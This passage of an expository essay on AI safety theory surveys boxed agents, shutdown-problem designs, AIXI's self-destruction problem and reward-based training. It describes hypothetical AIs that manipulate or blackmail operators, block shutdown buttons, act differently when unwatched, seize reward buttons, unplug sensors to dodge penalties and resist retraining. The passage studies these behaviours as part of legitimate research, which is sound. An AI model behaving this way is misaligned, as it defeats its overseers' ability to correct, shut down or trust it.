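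*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with confinement. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode starts only after an operator has come in and the door has locked again.

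Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode alone. Anything it persuades the operator to do outside the room happens after that episode's rewards are fixed, so power in the outside world can't help it, and any power it seeks is within the room. They present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

This works only if the agent believes that its reward is the number the operator typed. It might instead come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well.

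Cohen and colleagues therefore bias the agent towards models of the world that need little memory. If a model uses ℓ memory cells to compute what happens during an episode, its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more cells than a model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens.

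They call a model benign if, roughly, its rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent caused in the same episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will at some point settle on benign models and keep to them. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues don't prove this, but they cite a leaderboard on which the better game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments.
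- Nobody has tampered with the computer. (The room also has to keep information in.)

They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, so its lack of ambition isn't just due to incompetence.

Both theorems describe what happens in the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

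The operator is less well protected than people outside. If he has been giving a reward of 0.8 per step and starts to leave with 50 steps to go, the agent stands to lose 40, so it has a reason to talk him into staying. It also gets more reward for a convincing answer than for a correct one that he fails to recognise. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the faults and try again. That seems too optimistic for an answer such as a drug recipe, which could hurt people before anyone finds the fault. The agent has no reason to want that harm or to prevent it.

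Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves.

### Wanting to be switched off

A designer can also try to change the agent's preferences instead of limiting what it can reach. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers an agent that can block its shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. The paper shows that if the agent's preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions, we can be sure it will leave the button alone only when it values shutdown and carrying on exactly equally. If both are worth 5, the agent will block the button when a new errand raises the value of carrying on to 5.01, and press it when that value drops to 4.99. Another theorem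 in the paper shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button, as the far-sighted coffee robot would.

One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to an agent with an aversion to interfering. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such an agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. He explains this by distinguishing what the dog wants in general from what it wants given a request. Thornley considers aversion a good target for training but fears that training will fail to produce it, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resisting, but not one that avoids it by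 satisfying its user.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them once it has done useful work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can open on its own only by cracking a code. As long as it can't crack the code, it works for people in exchange for access to the safe. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, and the designers find out that it had acquired a dangerous ability.

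Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined, for instance, as computing power below some threshold. The goal of shutting down also avoids the endless checking in Bostrom's 32-paperclip example, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything. And an agent can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since it would have to be running to believe anything.

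An agent rewarded only for being shut down has no drive to survive, but it may do a lot of harm to get shut down. Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 when it shuts down, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it does the laundry, its owner switches it off after 200 steps, so doing the laundry is worth about 0.13. If it chases the dog, the owner panics and switches it off within five steps, so chasing the dog is worth about 0.95. The robot therefore chases the dog. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2015, that an agent with this goal would manipulate people into shutting it down.

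Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a slower route to shutdown. When the robot misbehaves, they could immediately cut most of its computing power, so that it can do nothing more to speed up its shutdown, and then wait a long time before turning it off fully. If chasing the dog led to a wait of 300 steps, it would be worth about 0.05, and the robot would do the laundry instead. But this works only if everybody near the robot cooperates. If there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that somebody panics and unplugs it, chasing the dog is again the better policy.

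Goldstein and Robinson also argue that failures will be safe, because the misbehaving agent ends up switched off and its designers can correct the next version. This is reasonable for an agent that produces disturbing pictures to annoy its user, but it doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic. They mention several such cases. An agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people. An agent that regarded every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world to eliminate them all. An agent that expected only one chance to shut down might disempower humanity first so that nobody could interfere, although Goldstein and Robinson think it would usually do better to simply try to shut down.

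Training could also go slightly wrong. An agent might learn to value pressing the shutdown button, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. If it learned to value the number of times it shut down, it would need somebody to keep switching it back on, and would again have a reason to preserve itself.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to build an agent that neither seeks nor resists shutdown. He calls each possible life of the agent a trajectory and proposes that the agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

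Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and either plain mint or mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. This would be impossible if each flavour had a single numerical score, because pistachio's score would have to equal two different scores. Such preferences are incomplete, and they avoid the earlier theorem because a small improvement to one option no longer makes it preferred to the other. Thornley's agent has no preference between a longer life and a shorter one, even after a huge improvement to one of them.

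He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as if certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, and somebody will shut it down either at noon or in the evening. It could block the shutdown button in the morning by giving up one paperclip.

| Action | Paperclips if it stops at noon | Paperclips if it stops in the evening | Chance of lasting until evening | Expected paperclips |
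|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 90% | 90 |

Suppose an agent has an even chance of being shut down early, with a reward of 10, or later, with a reward of 100. Blocking the shutdown button cuts the chance of early shutdown to 10% but reduces either reward by 1. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because this raises its expected reward from 55 to 90. Thornley's agent only compares outcomes with the same shutdown time, 9 with 10 and 99 with 100, so it leaves the button alone. The argument requires blocking to reduce the rewards at least slightly, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer leaving the button alone.

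The agent in this example is misaligned, since it cares only about paperclips. It lets people shut it down, but it can still hurt them. If taking wire from the neighbour's bicycle would let it make 12 paperclips by noon or 110 by evening, it would take the wire. If it worked faster with its owner locked out of the workshop, it would lock him out, and he could no longer reach the shutdown button. Thornley offers the design as a third line of defence, in case training produces neither an aligned agent nor a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

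The agent might not protect itself from accidents either. If a fall down the stairs counts as shutdown, it won't give up even one paperclip to avoid falling. Thorstad argues that designs made to solve the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, a loss known as a "safety tax", and that we need to know how strongly agents would resist shutdown before we can tell whether that loss is worth accepting.

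Training such an agent takes care because it has to choose randomly between lengths, and an ordinary Markov decision process never requires randomness. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so it has to vary its choices at random. He reports that he and his colleagues found this worked well for simple reinforcement learning agents.

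An argument like Omohundro's about the driver who goes in circles applies to incomplete preferences. Someone with the ice-cream preferences above could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences and so lose the property that keeps it neutral about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid ending up worse off by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his proposal requires only that the agent can do it.

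*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which the robot's payoff is how well it satisfies a human's preferences, whereas Thornley's proposal doesn't need the robot to care about human preferences. In the game, the human signals their preferences to the robot along with whether to shut down. One requirement is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other.

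### Traits instead of outcomes

The designs so far all produce agents that pursue outcomes. In *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs* (2025), MacDermott considers an AI that instead tries to embody a trait, such as being a loyal friend. It would still plan, for example when organising a birthday party, but only as far as being a good friend required. If training aimed at an AI that maximises human flourishing and produced one with a slightly different target, the best way to reach that target might be to take over the world first. MacDermott asks whether an AI that learned a slightly wrong version of loyal friendship would also have a reason to take over. He doesn't claim to have proved that it wouldn't, or to know how to define the difference between the two kinds of AI mathematically.

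One comment under the post illustrates the difference with a robot that has to record the temperature of a room. If the robot tries to minimise the gap between the record and the real temperature, it may fix the thermostat at 20 degrees and write "20" for ever. If its policy is to copy the reading into the log, it has no reason to touch the thermostat.

Other commenters objected that power would help a virtuous agent too. For example, an agent that valued equality could seize power and enforce equality on everybody. MacDermott answered that he could conceive of both an agent that works hard now to be more virtuous later and one that is just virtuous now. The first kind is pursuing an outcome, its own future virtue, so it has the usual reasons to survive and gain power. The second kind lacks those reasons unless, as another commenter warned, its trait gives it a task so hard that it needs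 power to complete it.

MacDermott acknowledges that the traits could be bad ones. An agent could embody cruelty as consistently as kindness, and it would then hurt people without being motivated by power or a long life. Even loyalty to one person can be bad for others. A robot meant to be a loyal friend might become a jealous one and hide the letters your other friends send you, even if it had no interest in ruling the world.

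## AIXI and the attempt to teach it not to destroy itself

Thornley's agent lets people shut it down because its designers gave it no preference about when to stop. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, might destroy itself even though it maximises reward and nobody has altered its preferences. When Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a capable agent would usually protect itself, they assumed it would know that its choices depend on a working machine. AIXI's definition doesn't include the machine it runs on, and researchers disagree about whether a trainer with a punishment button could make up for that omission.

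### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k it takes an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, and this continues until a final step m:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\dots+r_m\right]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

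The last sum weighs the possible environments. Each q is a program that might be producing everything the agent sees, and U is a universal computer that runs q on a list of actions and prints the resulting observations and rewards. AIXI discards every program that would have printed something different from what the agent has seen so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

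Suppose a robot has pressed a button ten times and received a reward each time. This history fits both a 20-bit program that rewards every press and a 30-bit program that rewards every press except the eleventh. If these are the only candidates, AIXI gives the longer program a probability of about 0.1%, and discards it if the eleventh press brings a reward.

The rest of the formula describes how AIXI plans. For each action it could take now, AIXI averages over the percepts (observations with their rewards) that might follow at each step up to step m, assuming that it will take the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

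No computer could run this calculation in full, partly because no general method can tell whether a program will ever print its next output. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t per step. Its running time grows as t·2^l, which makes it too slow for anything but toy problems. Hutter reports that one rougher approximation learned noughts and crosses and Pac-Man without knowing the rules in advance.

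### A player outside the game

None of the programs AIXI considers can contain AIXI's own calculation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private working tape that the other cannot reach. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic".

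Every program in the formula receives the agent's actions as input, so it predicts what follows from an action but not how the agent chooses it. Each later "max" also means that AIXI plans as if it will still choose the best action at that step. AIXI can therefore represent a world in which the robot's arm has stopped moving, but not one in which damage makes the calculation itself pick worse actions.

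AIXI's hypotheses also can't include AIXI itself, because they cover only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable. AIXItl is computable, but it is far larger than the programs it considers.

### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had claimed that an agent like AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened.

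Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI comes across an anvil. If the anvil crushes its computer, the robot will never choose anything again. But it plans as if it will keep choosing actions, so it treats crushing the computer as another experiment it hasn't tried. Bensinger suggests several things it might expect afterwards. If it has always lived in a laboratory, it may expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If grit has been getting into its camera lens, it may expect to see better without the lens. It may even expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body holding it back.

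This reverses the usual worry about instrumental convergence, which is that a chess robot has a reason to attack anyone reaching for its plug if it understands what unplugging would do. A robot that doesn't connect the plug with its own choices lacks that reason, but it also lacks the caution it needs to avoid damage.

Hutter had seen part of the difficulty in 2003. He argued that a malfunctioning robot does its task less well and so receives less reward, which gives it a reason to maintain itself. But some failures come without warning. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stop and receive zero reward from then on, before it can learn about recharging. Hutter concluded that a robot can't start from scratch. Animals have reflexes, internal rewards tied to the condition of their organs, and sometimes a protected childhood, and he thought robots would need something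 similar.

### Small punishments

In the dialogue, Xia starts from Hutter's suggestion that a person could watch the agent and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. A punishment button would work the same way. The trainer lowers the reward a little as the robot starts to lift the anvil, or raises the reward as the robot backs away from the rim of a volcano. The robot only has to predict that some actions bring less reward, and doesn't need to understand death.

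Suppose the trainer subtracts 1 from the robot's reward when it is eight metres from a cliff edge, 2 at four metres and 4 at two metres. A short program that doubles the punishment each time the distance halves fits all three cases and predicts a punishment of 8 at one metre. AIXI would then avoid the edge without ever having been there. Xia also expects AIXI to generalise across dangers, so that if approaching eight deadly things has hurt, it would predict that approaching a ninth will hurt too. She would also let engineers make small, barely safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet against a fuse and letting the robot see its right arm slow down.

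Bensinger grants that AIXI is superb at this kind of prediction. But he points out that a robot whose job is to rescue climbers can't simply keep away from cliffs, because it has to go to the edge and then make exactly the right movements. Punishing a robot for tampering with its memory also teaches it little if the tampering makes it forget the punishment. Xia's answer is to punish it for getting close to such tampering, which works for hazards the trainers have thought of.

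His first main objection is that the robot learns only what its trainers think is deadly. Suppose radiation in a storeroom damages circuits, and the trainers don't know it is there. AIXI might work out from its instruments that the room is radioactive, but if it also predicts that nobody will press the button, it expects no punishment and has no reason to stay out. The laundry robot had a similar defect, because it rolled slowly enough to keep the dog from yelping but did not avoid harming it.

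Bensinger also argues that small punishments that soon end don't teach a fear of permanent loss. The robot might suspect that there is a heap of reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out. Say it earns 0.5 per step with 1,000 steps to go, so that staying at the top is worth 500. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bottom pays 1 per step, and a 99% chance that life there continues as before, after a punishment of 3 for going over the edge. Jumping is then worth

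$$0.01\times1{,}000+0.99\times500-3=502$$

and the robot jumps. If it gave a probability of just over 0.4% to getting nothing ever again, it would stay at the top. Small punishments don't supply that 0.4%, because every punishment the robot has received has come to an end. With only 500 steps to go, the chance of treasure would be worth 2.5, less than the punishment, so here the more far-sighted robot is the more reckless one.

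The remaining objection concerns AIXI's behaviour when nobody is watching. AIXI will learn that the trainer's hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and it will give weight to the hypothesis that there is no punishment without the hand. When the trainer goes to lunch, AIXI can test this hypothesis at little risk by walking up to the cliff. It will not be punished, because the hypothesis is true. Better prediction makes this problem worse, and with enough experience AIXI would also predict that it could get the most reward by taking over the button.

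A trainer could use the same button to teach the robot not to hurt people. The robot would still learn only which injuries the trainer notices, and it would still have reason to behave differently when he is out of the room. But it is easier to teach the robot to avoid permanent harm to others than permanent harm to itself, because the robot survives injuring somebody else, and the trainer can then punish the injury itself for as long as he likes.

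### Bigger punishments, hell and a symbol for death

Xia first proposes making the punishment grow so steeply near the edge that the robot expects an infinite punishment if it falls. She immediately withdraws the proposal, because unlimited rewards and punishments would leave AIXI open to a version of Pascal's wager. Adding 100 bits to a program divides its weight by about 10³⁰, but those 100 bits can easily describe a punishment far larger than 10³⁰, so absurd threats would dominate every decision.

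A very large but limited punishment avoids this. Bensinger estimates that it would have to be about as large as all the reward the robot could still earn, which is 1,000 in the cliff example. A punishment that large would outweigh any treasure the robot might imagine, but avoiding it could come to dominate everything else the robot does. If the robot sees a one in a thousand chance of such a punishment each time it passes a window, the expected punishment for passing is 1, twice the reward it earns in a step.

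To make AIXI fear falling off a cliff, the trainers would also have to make it falsely predict that it would be punished after the fall. Nobody can punish a robot once the fall has destroyed it, and AIXI is an ideal predictor, designed to correct wrong predictions.

Xia next suggests editing the hypotheses directly, by deleting every program in which reward continues after signs of imminent death. Bensinger replies that somebody would then have to list every pattern of pixels a camera might record just before the robot dies. It would be easy to delete programs in which reward continues after a particular clock tick, but accidents don't keep to a timetable. (For the same reason, it doesn't help that AIXI ignores rewards after step m. The programmer sets m in advance, and an anvil can fall before then.)

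Her strangest proposal is to put the agent through a simulated hell before giving it a body. It would remember a miserable existence without a body and expect to return to it if the body broke, so it would act much as if it feared death. Bensinger replies that if AIXI is too afraid of hell to test whether it would return there, the fear will probably spread to harmless things. If the fear stays contained, he argues, AIXI will eventually find evidence that people put it in a hell chamber for a while and that its time there had nothing to do with anvils. He expects an agent built on such delusions to be fragile, especially in environments its designers didn't foresee.

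The last repair, which is mathematically more respectable, is to let programs print a special symbol for death that nothing else can follow, or simply stop. Either would represent death correctly, but Bensinger argues that AIXI would hardly ever expect to die. A program that prints the robot's whole history and then stops when an anvil falls needs a rule that nothing in the history supports, which makes it longer than a program without the rule.

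In the cliff example, the robot jumps if the extra rule for death takes eight bits or more, because the probability of death then falls below 0.4%. But treasure at the bottom of the cliff also needs an extra rule. If both rules are the same length, the two possibilities cancel, since treasure would gain the robot 500 and death would lose it 500, and the small punishment is enough to keep it at the top. Bensinger's argument therefore requires AIXI to find unseen treasure more plausible than permanent loss. That may be true of a robot that has often found rewards in new places and has never seen a punishment last, but it doesn't follow from AIXI's definition.

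He also overstates his case when he treats death as absent from AIXI's hypotheses, because Martin and colleagues showed that the standard definition already allows percepts to stop. That helps Xia less than it seems to, because they also found that the longer the agent survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving.

### What AIXI's defenders can reply

AIXI's preference for shorter programs can also help the trainer. Suppose a trainer has punished the robot for going near fire, lava, acid and sharks. A program with the rule "damage to this body lowers reward" may be shorter than one that lists the four hazards separately, and will usually be shorter than one that adds an exception for anvils to the same rule. If the exception adds 15 bits, AIXI gives the longer program about 33,000 times less prior weight.

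This is a good answer to the objection that AIXI would learn only a list of forbidden places, but it works less well against the objection about trainers' mistakes. Each time the robot damages itself and the trainer doesn't notice, the simple rule makes a wrong prediction, and a program that models the trainer becomes more likely by comparison. The simple rule may be favoured early in training, but long and imperfect training favours the accurate model of the trainer.

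Built-in sensors would work better than a trainer's reward button, because they keep working when the trainer is away and can register damage that no trainer has thought of. Hutter imagined putting AIXI into a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO and basing its reward partly on its teachers and partly on its "well-being", measured by its battery level and the condition of its parts. Sensors still don't give the robot experience of permanent loss. Hutter thought a robot that grew up believing in heaven would probably kill itself, and he left open whether self-preservation could be entirely learned or would have to be partly innate.

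Several commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* thought its standard for AIXI was unfair. One wrote that his children would have died or been seriously injured by this sort of mistake if their parents hadn't watched them. Someone replied, accepting that starting without an idea of death isn't fatal to AIXI, but said the question is whether it "ever grows up". Another commenter noted that many people believe their minds are separate from the physical world and still learn from what happens to others. Such people also feel pain, though, which gives them a reason to protect their bodies whatever they believe about their minds.

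Commenters also discussed whether a robot could learn from an identical one. One suggested giving two robots cameras, letting each watch itself in a mirror, and then putting them in a room together. A critic replied that a twin's destruction is just another percept for the survivor, and that the programs an AIXItl considers can't include a full model of an AIXItl. The first commenter then imagined several AIXItl machines connected by cables that let each read the others' percepts. If somebody dropped an anvil on one machine and the rest read rubbish from its cable, they might conclude that an anvil would do the same to them. An incomplete model might be enough to reach that conclusion, but the definition doesn't specify which machine in the room is the agent itself.

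### A version that checks its own past choices

Wyeth and Hutter found a way for AIXI to learn about its hardware without representing its own computation. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls the result "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. Hardening changes how AIXI behaves off-policy, that is, after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen.

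Suppose AIXI picks "lift", but an electrode in its computer changes the command to "drop", and the arm drops. An ordinary version that goes by the recorded command detects no mismatch, since the record also says "drop". It treats the episode as if someone else had briefly chosen its action, so it learns nothing from the switch about how its environment works.

The hardened version ignores the recorded command. At every step it uses its percepts to recompute which actions it would have chosen. Here it finds that it would have chosen "lift", but it saw the arm drop. It must attribute the difference to something in the environment, and a program in which an electrode changes the robot's movements explains it. The agent can therefore model interference with the robot's computer as part of its environment.

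Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back, planning to behave properly this time. Suppose the hardened robot finds that its movements match its choices 100 times out of 100 in the corridor but only 6 times out of 10 in one room. It can then predict that about four in ten of its movements in that room will go wrong, and stay out if those errors would lose it enough reward.

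The same reasoning could protect the robot from the anvil. If engineers gently interfere with its computer in several ways and it learns that more interference means less control, the simplest extrapolation is that crushing the computer would end its control permanently. This answers the objection about short punishments better than a bigger punishment does, because the robot has evidence about the actual danger. That evidence also doesn't depend on anyone watching, since damage to the computer changes the robot's movements either way.

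The method still needs engineers who know which parts to interfere with and can do so without breaking them. The argument also assumes that the robot can work out exactly what it would have chosen, but a real machine can only approximate this. If a later, more powerful version disagrees with a choice it made earlier, it might mistake its own poor decision for interference. It could then conclude that more computing power protects it from interference, and seek more. This is only a possibility, but the attempt to teach the robot self-preservation would then have reintroduced one of Bostrom's convergent goals.

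### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

For years people assumed that AIXI fails when it is part of the world it reasons about, but when Wyeth (2025) announced his paper with Hutter, he wrote that he had been unable to find a solid formal proof of this. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most obvious repair, which is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one sequence that a single program might be producing. They call this agent joint AIXI. They don't prove that AIXI will destroy itself, and they don't model training by punishment.

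AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything the programs can produce, so the true sequence isn't among the agent's hypotheses, and the usual guarantee that its predictions improve doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They use one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that for some sequences of actions, however many steps joint AIXI's method has seen, there are always later steps at which the probability it gives to the correct reward is below 1 by more than some fixed amount. The probability it gives to the whole correct series of rewards therefore shrinks to zero. If it gave each correct reward a probability of 90%, for example, it would give 100 correct rewards in a row a probability of about 0.003%. The original AIXI, which treats actions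 as given, does learn this environment.

The paper also has a positive result, which depends on removing the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's probability of death. Scaling the probabilities up until they add up to 1 removes this shortfall. For example, 0.7 and 0.2 become about 0.78 and 0.22. Joint AIXI's method then learns to predict every deterministic environment that never stops sending percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

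The change that lets the agent learn also makes it certain that its percepts will never stop, although it could still predict and try to avoid an endless run of zeros.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. They don't know how quickly the agent would learn, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequences of actions itself. If it wouldn't, the failure they prove might never happen in practice.

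### Agents that can model agents like themselves

Wyeth and Hutter prefer another approach, which uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It sometimes answers at random where a fixed answer would contradict itself. An agent with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can include its own behaviour among its hypotheses. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

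Wyeth used this approach in July 2025 to define what he calls self-reflective AIXI. It predicts its own future actions and plans only the next one, so it doesn't assume that it will always be in control. If its hardware sometimes replaces its choice with a random action, it can learn this and allow for it without the hardened version's extra step. The two versions respond differently to some other faults, for example one that always swaps "left" and "right". Hardened AIXI can learn to choose "right" in order to go left, but self-reflective AIXI evaluates the action that is actually carried out, so it chooses "left" and goes right. Wyeth considers that acceptable, because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants to take if it has control.

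Doubting its own future choices can also make the agent too timid. Wyeth describes an agent that is an excellent swimmer and must decide whether to swim to a better island. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink. Ordinary AIXI assumes it will swim, so it jumps in. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. The self-reflective agent jumps only if it is more than 50% confident that it will choose to swim, and if it never jumps, it never learns whether it would. Wyeth published a theorem that, roughly, an agent with enough initial trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken.

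*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, November 2025) developed the approach further. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. The paper proves that their predictions become accurate if the true universe is among those they consider, and it uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. The paper is mainly about cooperation. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

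One of the critic's objections to the commenters' twins was that an AIXItl can't include a full model of a machine like itself. An agent of this kind, whose hypotheses include itself, can at least consider that it and its twin run on the same sort of hardware. Seeing an anvil land on the twin could then count as evidence about what an anvil would do to the agent.

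## Whether training by reward produces an agent that pursues reward

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained robot may not. In much of deep reinforcement learning, a separate program uses the rewards to adjust the robot's neural network, and after training the robot may never receive another reward. We therefore can't determine what the robot has learned from a punishment by working out which policy earns the most reward.

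### Three lessons from one penalty

Suppose the manufacturer trained the laundry robot with a penalty of 5 for every yelp the microphone picks up, and the robot now goes through the kitchen whenever the dog is asleep in the corridor. The robot may have learned to pursue high reward, and to avoid hurting the dog as a means to that. It may have become averse to hurting the dog. Or it may have a narrow habit with no goal behind it, such as turning left when something brown is on the corridor floor.

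If the robot can unplug the microphone in 5 steps without anyone finding out, it has a safe way to prevent the penalty. A basket taken through the kitchen is worth about 8.2. The first basket taken through the corridor is worth 8.6, even after the delay for unplugging, and later baskets are worth 9.0.

| What training taught | The robot can unplug the microphone | The dog is asleep in the garden, where the robot has never worked |
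|---|---|---|
| A goal of high reward | Unplugs it and drives over the tail | Spares the dog if it expects a penalty there |
| An aversion to hurting the dog | Leaves it and uses the kitchen | Goes round the dog |
| A narrow habit | Leaves it and uses the kitchen | May drive over the tail |

The microphone case doesn't distinguish aversion from habit, so the table also includes the garden case. The first column is not fully reliable either. A robot that wants reward will leave the plug alone if it suspects a test. An averse robot that is still learning might also interfere with the equipment if it expects someone to use rewards to train away its aversion. Quintin Pope, who developed some of these ideas with Turner, made this point about an AI with a reward button. The AI might want control of the button just to stop anyone from changing its values, which is an example of Bostrom's goal-content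 integrity.

### An argument about constant correction

An early version of this disagreement appeared in a 2013 online discussion about an AI that is told to make humans happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. One commenter thought this unrealistic because developers would have been punishing such misreadings since long before the AI was intelligent. For example, a user who asked for a sweater and got a tiny one that saved yarn would complain. The commenter argued that an AI that kept making such mistakes would barely be fit for clerical work. After years of correction, the commenter expected, an AI would show its user a plan before building a house and ask permission before doing anything people might dislike.

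Another commenter accepted the prediction but explained it differently. The AI would have learned to avoid whatever makes its trainers type "bad AI". While it is weak, it can do that only by asking what they want, but once it is strong enough, it can stop them from typing. On this view, the years of polite questions are no evidence that the AI is safe, because an AI that wanted only to avoid bad feedback would have asked the same questions.

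The first commenter replied that learning can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even if a very different one would score better. Early in training, the AI comes to equate its reward with doing what people want. It then judges every plan by that standard, so it rejects any plan to press its own reward button. The commenter expected most practical learning methods to get stuck this way, though AIXI would not.

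This reply explains how an early conception could last, but it doesn't show that the conception would be the right one. "Do what people want" and "keep them from typing 'bad AI'" both fit the early lessons, and an AI could get stuck on either.

A later, more precise exchange in the same discussion considered a robotic arm whose trainers press a button whenever it writes a prime number on a blackboard. One participant argued that the robot would learn a function that scores the blackboard by its primes, and choose arm movements that raise the score. Pressing the button adds no primes, so the robot would have no reason to press it, even if it correctly predicted that pressing would change what it aims for later. His opponent pointed out that if learning continues, trainers can retrain the robot to write squares instead of primes. By the same process, a robot that pressed the button and got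 a reward would start learning to keep pressing it.

Both views are right, but they apply to different moments. The learned function determines whether the robot presses the button for the first time. If it does, the learning process determines what happens next, so much depends on whether that first press ever occurs.

### What a reward does to the network

Turner, whose theorems about power we have already met, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of trained agents, meaning that it isn't the thing they try to bring about. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, the algorithm used in the SafeLife experiments. In the simplest of these methods, the agent takes action a in state s, a total reward G follows, and the training program changes the network's weights θ by

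$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s, and α is a small step size. If G is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action in similar situations, and if G is negative, it becomes less likely to. G affects only the size and sign of the change, so the network does not need to represent reward, or even receive G as an input.

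In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Say you go for pizza because you want to see your friends and know a place nearby. The pleasant taste strengthens those thoughts. It would strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if you had been thinking that. Similarly, rewarding a robot for collecting litter mostly strengthens its litter-related computations. The robot may understand that pressing its reward button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. If it cares about litter, that is a reason not to press, because it would then collect less. Here instrumental convergence counts against tampering, because the robot protects the goal it already has.

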